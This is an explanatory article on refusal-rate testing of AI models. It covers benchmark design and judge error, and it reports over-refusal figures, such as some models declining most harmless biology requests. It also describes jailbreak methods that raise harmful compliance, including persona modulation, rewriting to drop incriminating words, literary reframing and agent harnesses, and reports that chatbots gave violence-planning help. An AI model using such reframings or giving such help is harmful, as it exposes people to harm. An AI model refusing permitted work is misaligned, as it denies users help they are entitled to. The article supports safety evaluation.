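# Why refusal tests built on direct requests misjudge how safe an AI model is

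## What a refusal test measures

A refusal test is a way to measure the safety of an AI language model, the kind of program behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers send the model requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a fraud, and calculate the share it declines, called the refusal rate. In the simplest version, the direct-request test (or refusal probe), each request openly states what the asker wants, usually in a single message. Developers publish refusal rates in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model at release, and outside researchers use these rates to compare models.

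### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Refusal comes from later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains its models to refuse.

The model first learns from examples. To make them, engineers give a reasoning model a safety-related request and the company's written policy for that kind of request, and have it work out an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the policy text and train on the remaining request, reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Under the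 older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests by their wording into those it answers in full and those it refuses outright. Yuan and colleagues called the result brittle and gave an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The model refused a technical question that sounded malicious but fully answered a differently worded version that asked for the same information. One pair of prompts can't show how often this happens, but it does show why a test that uses only one kind of wording might mislead.

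OpenAI's newer method, which it built into GPT-5, scores the answer and leaves the refusal itself out of the reward. One scoring model rates the safety of the answer, *s*, from 0 to 1. Another rates its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A plainly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward because *h* is low. For a doubtful request, the answer with the highest reward is therefore often something in between, such as general information without the operational detail, or a refusal with a safer suggestion.

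Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on a pair of models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The newer method made answers safer when a request could have been either innocent or malicious, but the two models were about equally safe on openly malicious requests. A direct-request test consists of openly malicious requests, so it would have missed most of the improvement.

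### From request to percentage

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench*, a direct-request test that later researchers have reused and a good example of how such tests are built. It covers 44 topics with ten requests each, 440 in all. They kept the numbers equal because, in ten older test sets, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud, so a model that handled fraud well could score well overall. They wrote every request in the base set as a plain instruction, then added 8,800 variants in other languages, styles and encodings to see how much the wording mattered.

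The model under test then answers each request, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer was a refusal, harmful or useful. Testers mostly use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human verdicts and found that a small model trained on them agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as far larger models did. Finally, testers divide the number of refusals by the number of requests.

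Most of the difficulty in a refusal test is in setting the rule the judge uses to tell refusal from fulfilment. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. They count everything else as refusal, including an answer that begins "Sure" but gives no help.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each, with 132 from SORRY-Bench and 68 from a collection of real user conversations. The models did not comply in 77% of the 3,200 attempts, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. A filter outside the model blocked the remaining 2%. The rate of full or partial compliance ranged from 8% for the most restrictive model to 38% for the least restrictive.

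The topic mattered about as much as the model. Non-compliance reached 95% on violent crimes but 47% on specialised advice, which includes medical and legal questions. A prompt set with more violence and less advice would have given the same models a higher average non-compliance rate. The judge also adds some error. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which matched the human label on 95 of 100 answers. That is accurate enough to separate 8% from 38%, but too imprecise to reliably rank two models that differ by a point.

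### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Safety reports use several percentages that sound alike. They differ in what testers send and in what they count.

| Rate | What testers send | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests | Answers that decline |
| Harmful completion rate | Any requests, whether or not they look harmful | Answers that a judge classes as harmful |
| Attack success rate | Attempts to get past a model's safeguards | Attempts that a judge counts as successful |
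| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Answers that decline |

The attempts in the third row are meant as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help that its safety training should prevent. They usually come from red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail.

An answer can be harmless without being counted as a refusal, so subtracting a refusal rate from 100 does not measure danger. Suppose someone asks a model how to read a partner's private messages in secret. The model replies that this is illegal in many countries, explains in general terms why messaging services encrypt conversations, and suggests counselling for couples who have stopped trusting each other. A program that searches for refusal phrases will record a non-refusal, because the answer contains no "sorry" or "I can't". A judge who looks for usable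 help will find none and record a harmless answer. Under the SORRY-Bench rule, the same answer is a refusal.

The share of answers that are not refusals can be much larger than the share that give harmful help. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on 50 openly harmful chemistry requests, sending each one three times. A keyword search found explicit refusals in 46.0% of the answers, while a panel of three model judges found harmful help in 2.7%. Counting the other 54% as harmful would have overstated the rate of harmful help twentyfold. It is unclear what the remaining half of the answers contained. Some may have been sensible redirections and others failed attempts at the chemistry. The paper warns that technical errors are unlikely to keep protecting people as models improve.

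*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 answers labeled harmless, written in Chinese and Hindi by four small models. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A model that is safe because it cannot follow a question in Hindi may stop being safe as its Hindi improves.

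An answer can also refuse and still be harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes answers that declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. A phrase search would score these as refusals, but Anthropic's graders marked many of them as failures under a standard the company calls deliberately conservative. For harmful requests, Anthropic publishes a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the answer did not facilitate the harm, and it reports over-refusal separately. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also treats safe handling of unsafe requests and unnecessary refusal of harmless ones as two results.

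There is good reason to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, separately from unsafe compliance. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and sorted each answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. On one test set, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both, so a model can avoid one failure without accepting the other. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032).

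Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful prompts. This holds for the rate they correlated with vulnerability, which was how often models refused *harmless* prompts. A direct-request test counts refusals of harmful prompts, and their result doesn't show that those are uninformative.

Attack success rate is also ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as one attempt. When Lee and colleagues put their chemistry requests to GPT-5.2 inside a role-play, 7.3% of the individual answers were harmful, but 12% of the requests drew a harmful answer at least once in three tries. They called both numbers attack success rates, and used the same name for results from direct requests, which involved no attack. Conversely, some refusal rates come from tests that do involve attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports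 that the company's model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those requests were designed to defeat refusal, so the results aren't comparable with refusal rates on plain questions.

### The model and the system around it

People seldom use a model on its own. Whoever deploys it usually places a system prompt before the conversation, which can include instructions to be more careful or more permissive. Separate filters called safeguard classifiers may screen requests and answers and block them regardless of what the model would say. Account rules set who may use the product and what happens to those who misuse it. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection as the layers of its approach to cybersecurity misuse, and it gives accounts that it assesses as higher risk a model that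 refuses a wider range of requests.

The deployed system also varies with how people reach the model. Developers send it requests from their own software through an interface called an API, and may add few instructions or none. The public mostly uses a consumer app, a chat product in which the provider adds its own instructions, filters and account rules. On Anthropic's test of single-message harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% with the consumer app's instructions. Anthropic ran both tests with its additional production safeguards off, so neither result measures the full product.

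One model can be released under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Such a model has no single refusal rate, because the rate depends on the product and the user.

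Adding layers to a system can make it less safe. Lee and colleagues placed unchanged models inside agent harnesses, software that connects a model to scientific tools and runs it through many steps. On its own, GPT-5.2 explicitly refused 98.7% of the direct chemistry requests, and it gave a harmful answer to 2% of them in at least one of three tries. Inside a harness called DrugAgent, the refusal rate fell to 18.7%, and the model gave a harmful answer to 72% of the requests at least once. Inside another harness, STELLA, the share of requests that got a harmful answer stayed at 2%. The study covers 50 requests from one field, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would have worked, but the 70-point difference is large enough that many answers could have been misjudged without eliminating it.

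### How the ways of asking add up

A person who wants harmful help can ask for it plainly or can reframe the request, putting the same aim into another form such as a role, a story or a professional pretext. One kind of reframing is persona modulation, which steers the model into a character more willing to comply than its default one. Each way of asking has its own success rate, and the overall rate of harmful answers is a weighted sum of them:

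$$H = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here *wᵢ* is the share of ill-intended requests that come in form *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share of requests in that form that get a harmful answer. The *wᵢ* add up to 1. A direct-request test estimates only the *p* for plain requests, and only if a judge has checked the non-refusals for harm. For GPT-6-Luna, counting every non-refusal as harmful would have put *p* at 54%, while judges put it at 2.7%.

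Take an invented model that gives harmful answers to 1% of direct requests and 30% of reframed ones. Suppose that 5% of ill-intended requests are reframed. Then

$$H = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.0095 + 0.0150 = 0.0245$$

or 2.45%. The direct-request test shows 1%. About three fifths of the harmful answers (0.0150 of 0.0245) come from the one request in twenty that the test leaves out. If half of the requests are reframed, the overall rate is 15.5%, and the test still shows 1%.

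With 5% of requests reframed, halving the reframed rate to 15% would lower the total from 2.45% to 1.70%, while halving the direct rate to 0.5% would lower it only to about 1.98%. Reframed requests contribute more to the total than direct ones once they make up more than about 3.2% of requests. These results depend on the invented rates of 1% and 30%. If reframing succeeded only 2% of the time, the direct-request test would give a figure close to the true total, whatever share of requests were reframed.

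Researchers have long had separate tests for each part. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford test suite, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined 100 plainly harmful requests, which they described as a heuristic "lower-bound", with one test set for jailbreaks and another for over-refusal. No prompt set can show how much weight each part should get, because that depends on the people who use a system and can shift as they learn which requests fail. The success rates for reframed requests are also uncertain, because they depend on which reframings the testers try and on whether the judge considers if a harmful-looking answer would actually be useful.

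People who disagree about refusal tests mostly disagree about what to include in this sum. Some think refusal rates on direct requests are a useful measure of a model's safety. Others think these rates overstate safety because they leave out the ways of asking that are most likely to get the model to comply. A third group thinks the jailbreak tests researchers use to correct for this overstate the danger.

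## The case for direct-request tests

The simplest argument for direct-request tests is that many people who want harmful help will just ask for it. A model that answers them makes that help available to everyone, including people acting on impulse and people who don't know how to get around a safeguard. Skilled attackers can also ask directly, so the success rate of direct requests is a minimum for what a determined person can get.

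Direct-request tests are also practical. Every model gets the same few hundred requests, and testers can easily repeat them on each new version to see what has changed. Jailbreak test results from different teams are hard to compare because they depend on how skilled the attackers were and how long they kept trying.

It is uncertain how many ill-intended people ask plainly, but some violent attackers have used ordinary chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes the January 2025 explosion of a Cybertruck in Las Vegas. The perpetrator had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Neither account shows how openly the attacker asked.

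A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 gives a better clue. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT use as linked to potential violence. The company banned the account months before the attack. The suspect evidently did not hide the subject well enough to avoid being flagged, though one case can't show what most people do.

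### What ten chatbots did with open questions

In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested how consumer chatbots respond to open questions about violence. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a total of more than 700 responses. CCDH published the results in *Killer Apps* in March 2026.

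The researchers asked four questions in each test. CNN's account, quoted by highplainsdem (2026) in the forum post *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*, gives the order. The first question suggested a troubled state of mind, the second asked about past acts of violence, and the last two asked for specific information about targets and then weapons. The finding that most chatbots gave guidance more than half of the time comes from the last two questions.

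The ten chatbots gave actionable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. The products differed widely. Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while My AI refused in 54% and Claude in 68%, according to the key findings reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine did so in only about 5% on average.

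This is good evidence that direct requests are a useful test. The researchers used no role, story or technical trick, and most of the products still helped. The results for Claude and My AI show that a consumer product could refuse these requests far more often than most did. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal", as Security Management reported.

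The study is weaker evidence for the usual one-message test. ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. A request for such a map is harmless from most people, but the user's earlier questions made this one alarming. A test that sent only the final request would probably have treated the map as a correct answer. The researchers were measuring whether a product took account of open warning signs earlier in a conversation, which a single message can't test.

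The percentages are also less precise than they look. Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the researchers divided 700 responses evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, and fewer of these count if the total includes answers to the first two questions. With 70 responses each, chance could plausibly explain the gap between My AI's 54% and Claude's 68%, but not the gap between Claude and Meta AI.

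Engadget reported that Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and that Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. The figures therefore describe the products as they were at the end of 2025. Researchers could rerun the same 18 scenarios to see whether the changes worked.

### How researchers build a good direct test

A direct-request test needs a defensible list of things to ask about. To make one for SORRY-Bench in 2024, Xie and colleagues pooled the categories of ten earlier test sets and split the broad ones. They used GPT-4 to sort the earlier requests into the new categories. Four of the researchers then read every request that did not fit and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one, repeating this until all four agreed that nothing was missing. The narrow categories let users leave out topics they consider acceptable, such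 as legal advice.

The finished test is quick and cheap to run. The small judge model that Xie and colleagues trained scores all 440 answers in about ten seconds on one graphics processor, while GPT-4o could take 20 minutes and cost $3. Searching the answers for refusal phrases is even faster, but the results matched human verdicts far less well than the small judge's did.

Because the judge cost so little to run, Xie and colleagues could test 56 models and track changes between versions. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama fulfilled 12% of the requests in its second generation and 35% in its third. The rate for Google's Gemini fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. A fixed set of requests makes such shifts easy to detect, but they don't always mean that a model has become more or less safe. Earlier GPT models refused most requests for advice on adult content, whereas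 GPT-4o answered most of them, in line with a policy that OpenAI had published in May 2024 after changing its view of what the model should refuse.

Good testers also check how much a score depends on wording. Xie and colleagues gave eight of the models reworded versions of the same 440 requests. Phrasing the requests as questions had effects ranging from a 2-percentage-point rise in fulfilment to a 13-point fall. Technical terms raised fulfilment in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points, and persuasive framings often raised it much more. A difference of a few points between two direct-request tests may therefore come from how the requests were written.

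A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests, so testers need harmless ones as well. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some contain a word with a second, innocent meaning, as when someone asks where to buy a can of coke. Others place violence in a video game or ask about a historical event. The researchers then made the smallest edits they could to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, they changed "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, to "kill a person".

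Using both safe and unsafe questions, Röttger and colleagues could tell a careful model from one that was merely reluctant. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14%. A small model from the French company Mistral almost never refused a safe question, but it also answered more of the unsafe ones than any other model. When the researchers added a protective system prompt, it gave fewer unsafe answers, but its full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4 did best, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions and answering nearly all of the safe ones, apart from some about privacy, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

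A few hundred handwritten questions exposed faults that developers could fix quickly. Llama 2's developers dropped the system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism. Mistral offered its protective prompt shortly after Röttger and colleagues sent the company its model's unsafe answers.

Röttger and colleagues did not present their unsafe questions as a full safety test. They thought the false refusals came from "lexical overfitting", meaning that models reacted too strongly to particular words. If an alarming word can make a model refuse a safe question, the same word may also be a large part of why the model refuses a harmful one, which makes correct refusals harder to interpret.

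### When nearly every leading model passes

In 2024, direct requests still distinguished well between models. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of the requests, 27 of the 56 models fulfilled 20% to 50%, and eight fulfilled more than half. By 2026, many leading models refused almost every openly dangerous request, at least in biology.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models two sets of biology requests, sending each request five times. The first set had 15 openly dangerous requests for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The second had 141 requests about designing and studying proteins, in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stayed the same and the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or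 a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Weidener and colleagues call this third kind of request "dual-use" because the work could serve either research or harm.

Eight of the models refused at least 95% of the time on the openly dangerous set.

| Model | Refused, openly dangerous | Refused, dual-use | Refused, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
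| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% |

Applied Scientific Intelligence later added a ninth such model, Claude Opus 4.8, to its public *RefusalBench* leaderboard. It refused 57% of the harmless requests, but two of the three judges had changed by then, so that figure is only roughly comparable with the others.

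A test made only of openly dangerous requests would give seven of the eight models in the table the same perfect score. Yet a biologist could use Grok 4.20 for nearly all of the harmless tasks and Kimi K2.6 for hardly any. One way to show the difference is Youden's *J*, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on dangerous ones:

$$J = \text{refusal rate}_{\text{dangerous}} - \text{refusal rate}_{\text{harmless}}$$

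A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. On the openly dangerous set, Grok 4.20 scores 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97, and Kimi K2.6 scores 1.00 − 0.915 = 0.085.

The same saturation can hide a change between versions. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, while the refusal rates on dual-use and openly dangerous requests stayed at 100%.

A defender of direct-request tests can fairly answer that over-refusal is a different problem and needs its own measurement. But a model's response to blatant requests is also a poor guide to its response to subtler ones, which matters for safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of openly dangerous requests but only 17% of dual-use ones. Nemotron 3 Super 120B, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, refused 89.3% of openly dangerous requests, just short of the 95% mark, and only 6.8% of dual-use ones.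 These low rates are not necessarily failures, because the dual-use requests describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might help to neutralise it.

The study also shows why refusal rates are hard to compare between models. On the openly dangerous set, all of the Claude refusals came from a content filter on Anthropic's service, so they don't show how the models would have responded without it. Weidener and colleagues then repeated 36 of the protein requests on five models with four system prompts. The Claude models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the prompts, while those of the other models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because one prompt included an explicit instruction to be restrictive. Testers therefore need to use the same system prompt for every model and publish it with the scores.

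The direct-request test still worked well for the models that refused least. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 tries on the openly dangerous set. A program scored these answers by searching for refusal phrases, so the test doesn't show how much of the help was usable. Refusing so rarely is still a serious warning about any model that people can use without further safeguards.

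### Requests that make their intent too obvious

Perfect scores would mean less if test requests were unusually easy to recognise as harmful. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that this is true of AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests from which researchers have built newer tests. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI.

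Golchin and Wetter began by counting the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets. Many were openly incriminating, such as "steal" and "commit identity theft", and some requests specified that the user wanted to avoid "getting caught". Golchin and Wetter think that even an unskilled wrongdoer would rarely write this way, because the words are so obviously likely to trigger a refusal. Counting words in a test set can't settle whether that is true, because it is a claim about how people behave.

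To check for repetition, researchers measured how similar the requests in each test set were to one another and compared the result with an equal number of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. At one similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests had no close match elsewhere in the set, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. At a much stricter threshold, more than 11% of the AdvBench requests were almost exact copies of others. HarmBench was less repetitive, but 16% of its requests still had close matches, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems used for comparison. A model that refuses ten versions of one request gets credit for ten refusals, although the tester learns little after the first.

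Golchin and Wetter then rewrote the requests to remove the incriminating language while keeping the harmful aim. They tested ten models, and a model judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and practical. On AdvBench, the average success rate was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% after the rewriting. On HarmBench, it rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewriting, it rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

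The increase is too large to dismiss, but removing alarming words explains only part of it. The rewriting also reframed some requests by moving them into a different setting, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The figures also depend on the judge's assessment of what would be practical in real life. Even so, a low success rate on AdvBench is weak evidence that a model will refuse requests with the same aims in less incriminating language.

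Newer tests avoid some of these faults. SORRY-Bench drew on earlier sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, but only 26 of its 440 requests are identical to earlier ones. Its base requests are still overt instructions to do something harmful. Direct-request tests are meant to contain such instructions, but that is also why a good result is hard to extend to other requests.

### What a failure and a pass can establish

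A failure on a direct request is easy to interpret. Once a judge confirms that the answer contains real help, the test has shown that people can get that help without special skill. The developer can't object that the attack was contrived or that few users would think of it. One confirmed failure shows that the model, as tested, does not reliably prevent that harm, though it doesn't establish how often the model fails.

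A pass is harder to interpret, partly because of sample size. Suppose a model refuses all *n* requests in a test, and the requests are independent examples of the same kind. If its true failure rate on such requests is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

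The limit is about 0.7% for 440 requests and about 3.9% for 75. But the 75 tries in RefusalBench were 15 requests sent five times each, and if the repeats added no information, the limit would be about 18%. Near-copies in a test set weaken the evidence from a perfect score in the same way.

Testing more requests would lower the upper limit on the failure rate, but only for requests like those in the test. If a model refused all of 10,000 varied and independent plain requests, its failure rate on such requests would probably be below 0.03%. The tester would still not know how often the model refuses the same requests in technical language, which made all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested comply more often.

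## The case that refusal rates overstate safety

Critics mostly accept that direct-request tests measure something real, but they argue that people read the results too broadly, treating a 99% refusal rate as evidence of how hard it is to get harmful help from a model by any route.

Researchers test whether refusal rates overstate safety by keeping the harmful aim the same and changing something else, such as the wording, the role the model plays or the software around it. They compare the share of refusals or harmful answers before and after. The reported differences range from below zero to more than 70 percentage points, so the method behind each figure matters.

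### The persona-modulation experiment

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, November 2023) describes an early test of persona modulation, which means giving a model a more compliant character. The researchers tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model.

They listed 43 categories of harm that providers' rules forbade, from tax evasion to terrorism, and had GPT-4 write one test question and 15 persona prompts for each. Each model answered each question three times under each of its persona prompts, which gave 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. For comparison, each model also answered each question 20 times with no persona, which gave 860 answers per model. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer contained harmful content of the intended kind.

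| Model | Harmful without a persona | Harmful with a persona | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 42.25 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 59.63 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 35.69 |

One paragraph of the paper gives 35.92% for Claude 2 and 61.03% for Vicuna. The abstract, results table and category breakdown all reverse these figures, as above, so Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three.

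Shah and colleagues summarised the GPT-4 result as a 185-fold increase. That ratio is imprecise because the baseline rate of 0.23% comes from only two harmful answers out of 860. With one harmful answer the increase would have been about 365-fold, and with three about 122-fold. Even if all 860 answers were independent, two harmful ones would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.03% to 0.84%, and so with a ratio of about 50 to 1,500. The rise in percentage points hardly depends on the baseline, and would still be more than 41 points if the true baseline were 0.84%.

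The 0.23% baseline is also a rate of harmful answers to questions that were often innocuous, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 refused 99.77% of harmful requests. GPT-4 wrote the test questions, and its own safeguards stopped it from making them very explicit. The question for the genocide category asked for the model's thoughts on population control, and the one for sexism asked about the roles of men and women in society. A model with no persona could answer these sensibly, and the judge would record a harmless answer. The experiment measured how often a persona led a model to answer such questions harmfully.

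The experiment contains few of the openly harmful requests that refusal tests use, so it is weaker evidence against those tests than its headline suggests. A comparison with SORRY-Bench strengthens the evidence slightly. Claude 2 was among the models that fulfilled fewer than 10% of SORRY-Bench's plain requests, yet it had the highest harmful completion rate under a persona in the experiment, so refusing plain requests well evidently did not protect it. The ranking of the three models is less certain, because Claude 2 received its personas in the user's message and the other two in the system prompt.

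The judge's errors probably made the persona effect look smaller than it was. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. Of the answers the judge flagged, 91% really were harmful (its precision), but it caught only 66% of the harmful ones (its recall). If the judge made errors at the same rates on GPT-4's persona answers, the true share of harmful answers was

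$$\frac{\text{flagged share} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.4248 \times 0.91}{0.66} \approx 0.59$$

or about 59% instead of 42%. "Harmful" here means that the text contained harmful content, which is a lower bar than giving someone useful help.

The categories with the highest rates mostly involved harmful opinions or persuasion. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 96.30% for promoting xenophobia, 82.96% for disinformation campaigns and 80.74% for sexism. Rates for practical crimes varied more, from 67.41% for tax evasion to 2.96% for theft, with illegal hacking at 22.96% and malware at 10.37%. Each category had only one question, so these differences may come from the questions as much as from the topics.

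### Research misconduct in four wordings

Later researchers have controlled the aim of the requests more tightly. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) contains 270 scenarios in which a researcher wants help breaking the rules of honest research, such as by reporting results that nobody measured. Each scenario has four improper versions and a benign one, in which the researcher asks for help doing the honest thing. Sixteen models from six developers answered all 1,350 prompts, giving 21,600 answers.

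The team wrote two improper versions of each scenario by hand, one open and one concealed. They then had Anthropic's Fable 5 rewrite both to sound more natural and to ask more directly for a piece of work, which made four. The facts and the user's motive stayed the same in all of them. In one scenario, a researcher's computing run stops before producing the last results. The open handwritten version asks whether estimating those results would be acceptable, and the open rewritten version asks the model to do it. The concealed versions present the estimating as an ordinary part of writing up the results.

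| Average refusal rate | Written by hand | Rewritten as a natural request for work |
|---|---|---|
| Openly improper | 79.4% | 55.5% |
| Concealed | 45.4% | 28.3% |

Concealment accounts for only part of the 51.1-point fall in the refusal rate, from 79.4% to 28.3%. Concealing the aim lowered refusal by 34.0 points in the handwritten versions and 27.2 points in the rewritten ones. Rewriting the prompt as a natural request for work lowered refusal by 23.9 points when the aim was open and 17.1 points when it was concealed.

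Many of the most overt prompts ask whether an action is acceptable, and an answer of "no" counts as a refusal even though nobody asked the model to do anything. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found, using 116 prompts and eight models, that changing a request for an action into a question about whether the action was acceptable raised refusal from 52% to 88%. A test made up of such questions would show that a model knows the rules, but it would be a poor guide to whether the model follows them when someone wants the work done.

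The fairest estimate of concealment's effect in SciIntBench is probably the fall in refusals from 55.5% to 28.3%, since both versions ask for work. Even by this estimate, concealment cuts refusals roughly in half. The 55.5% rate is also a problem for anyone relying on the most overt score, because the models helped in the other 44.5% of cases even though the request was still plainly improper.

Newer models refused more often than older ones, but the gap between wordings remained. It also appeared in machine learning, biomedicine and social science, the three fields the scenarios cover. For any one wording, refusal rates differed by at most 7.2 points between fields. No model was both the best at refusing the most covert requests and the most helpful on the benign ones.

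These percentages would not apply well to requests about weapons or violence, which developers have stronger reasons to train models to refuse. Meguimtsop and colleagues also designed the prompts as controlled comparisons and do not present them as a sample of researchers' real requests.

### Literary and scholarly rewriting

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with more dangerous requests. The researchers took harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They had a language model rewrite the prompts in five styles borrowed from literature and the humanities, and told it to keep the harmful goal. They sent each prompt as a single message and did not tailor it to a particular model.

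Across 31 models, the original prompts drew unsafe answers 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%. The least effective style reached 36.83% and the most effective 64.68%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 55.75%, which doesn't quite match its other figures, but the discrepancy is trivial compared with the gap of about 51 points between the original and rewritten prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 81.0%. Four of the models had refused nearly every openly dangerous request in RefusalBench, the biology test, but their results on rewritten prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differed widely.

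| Model | Refused, openly dangerous biology requests (RefusalBench) | Unsafe answers, rewritten weapons requests (Galisai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 61.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 80.0% |

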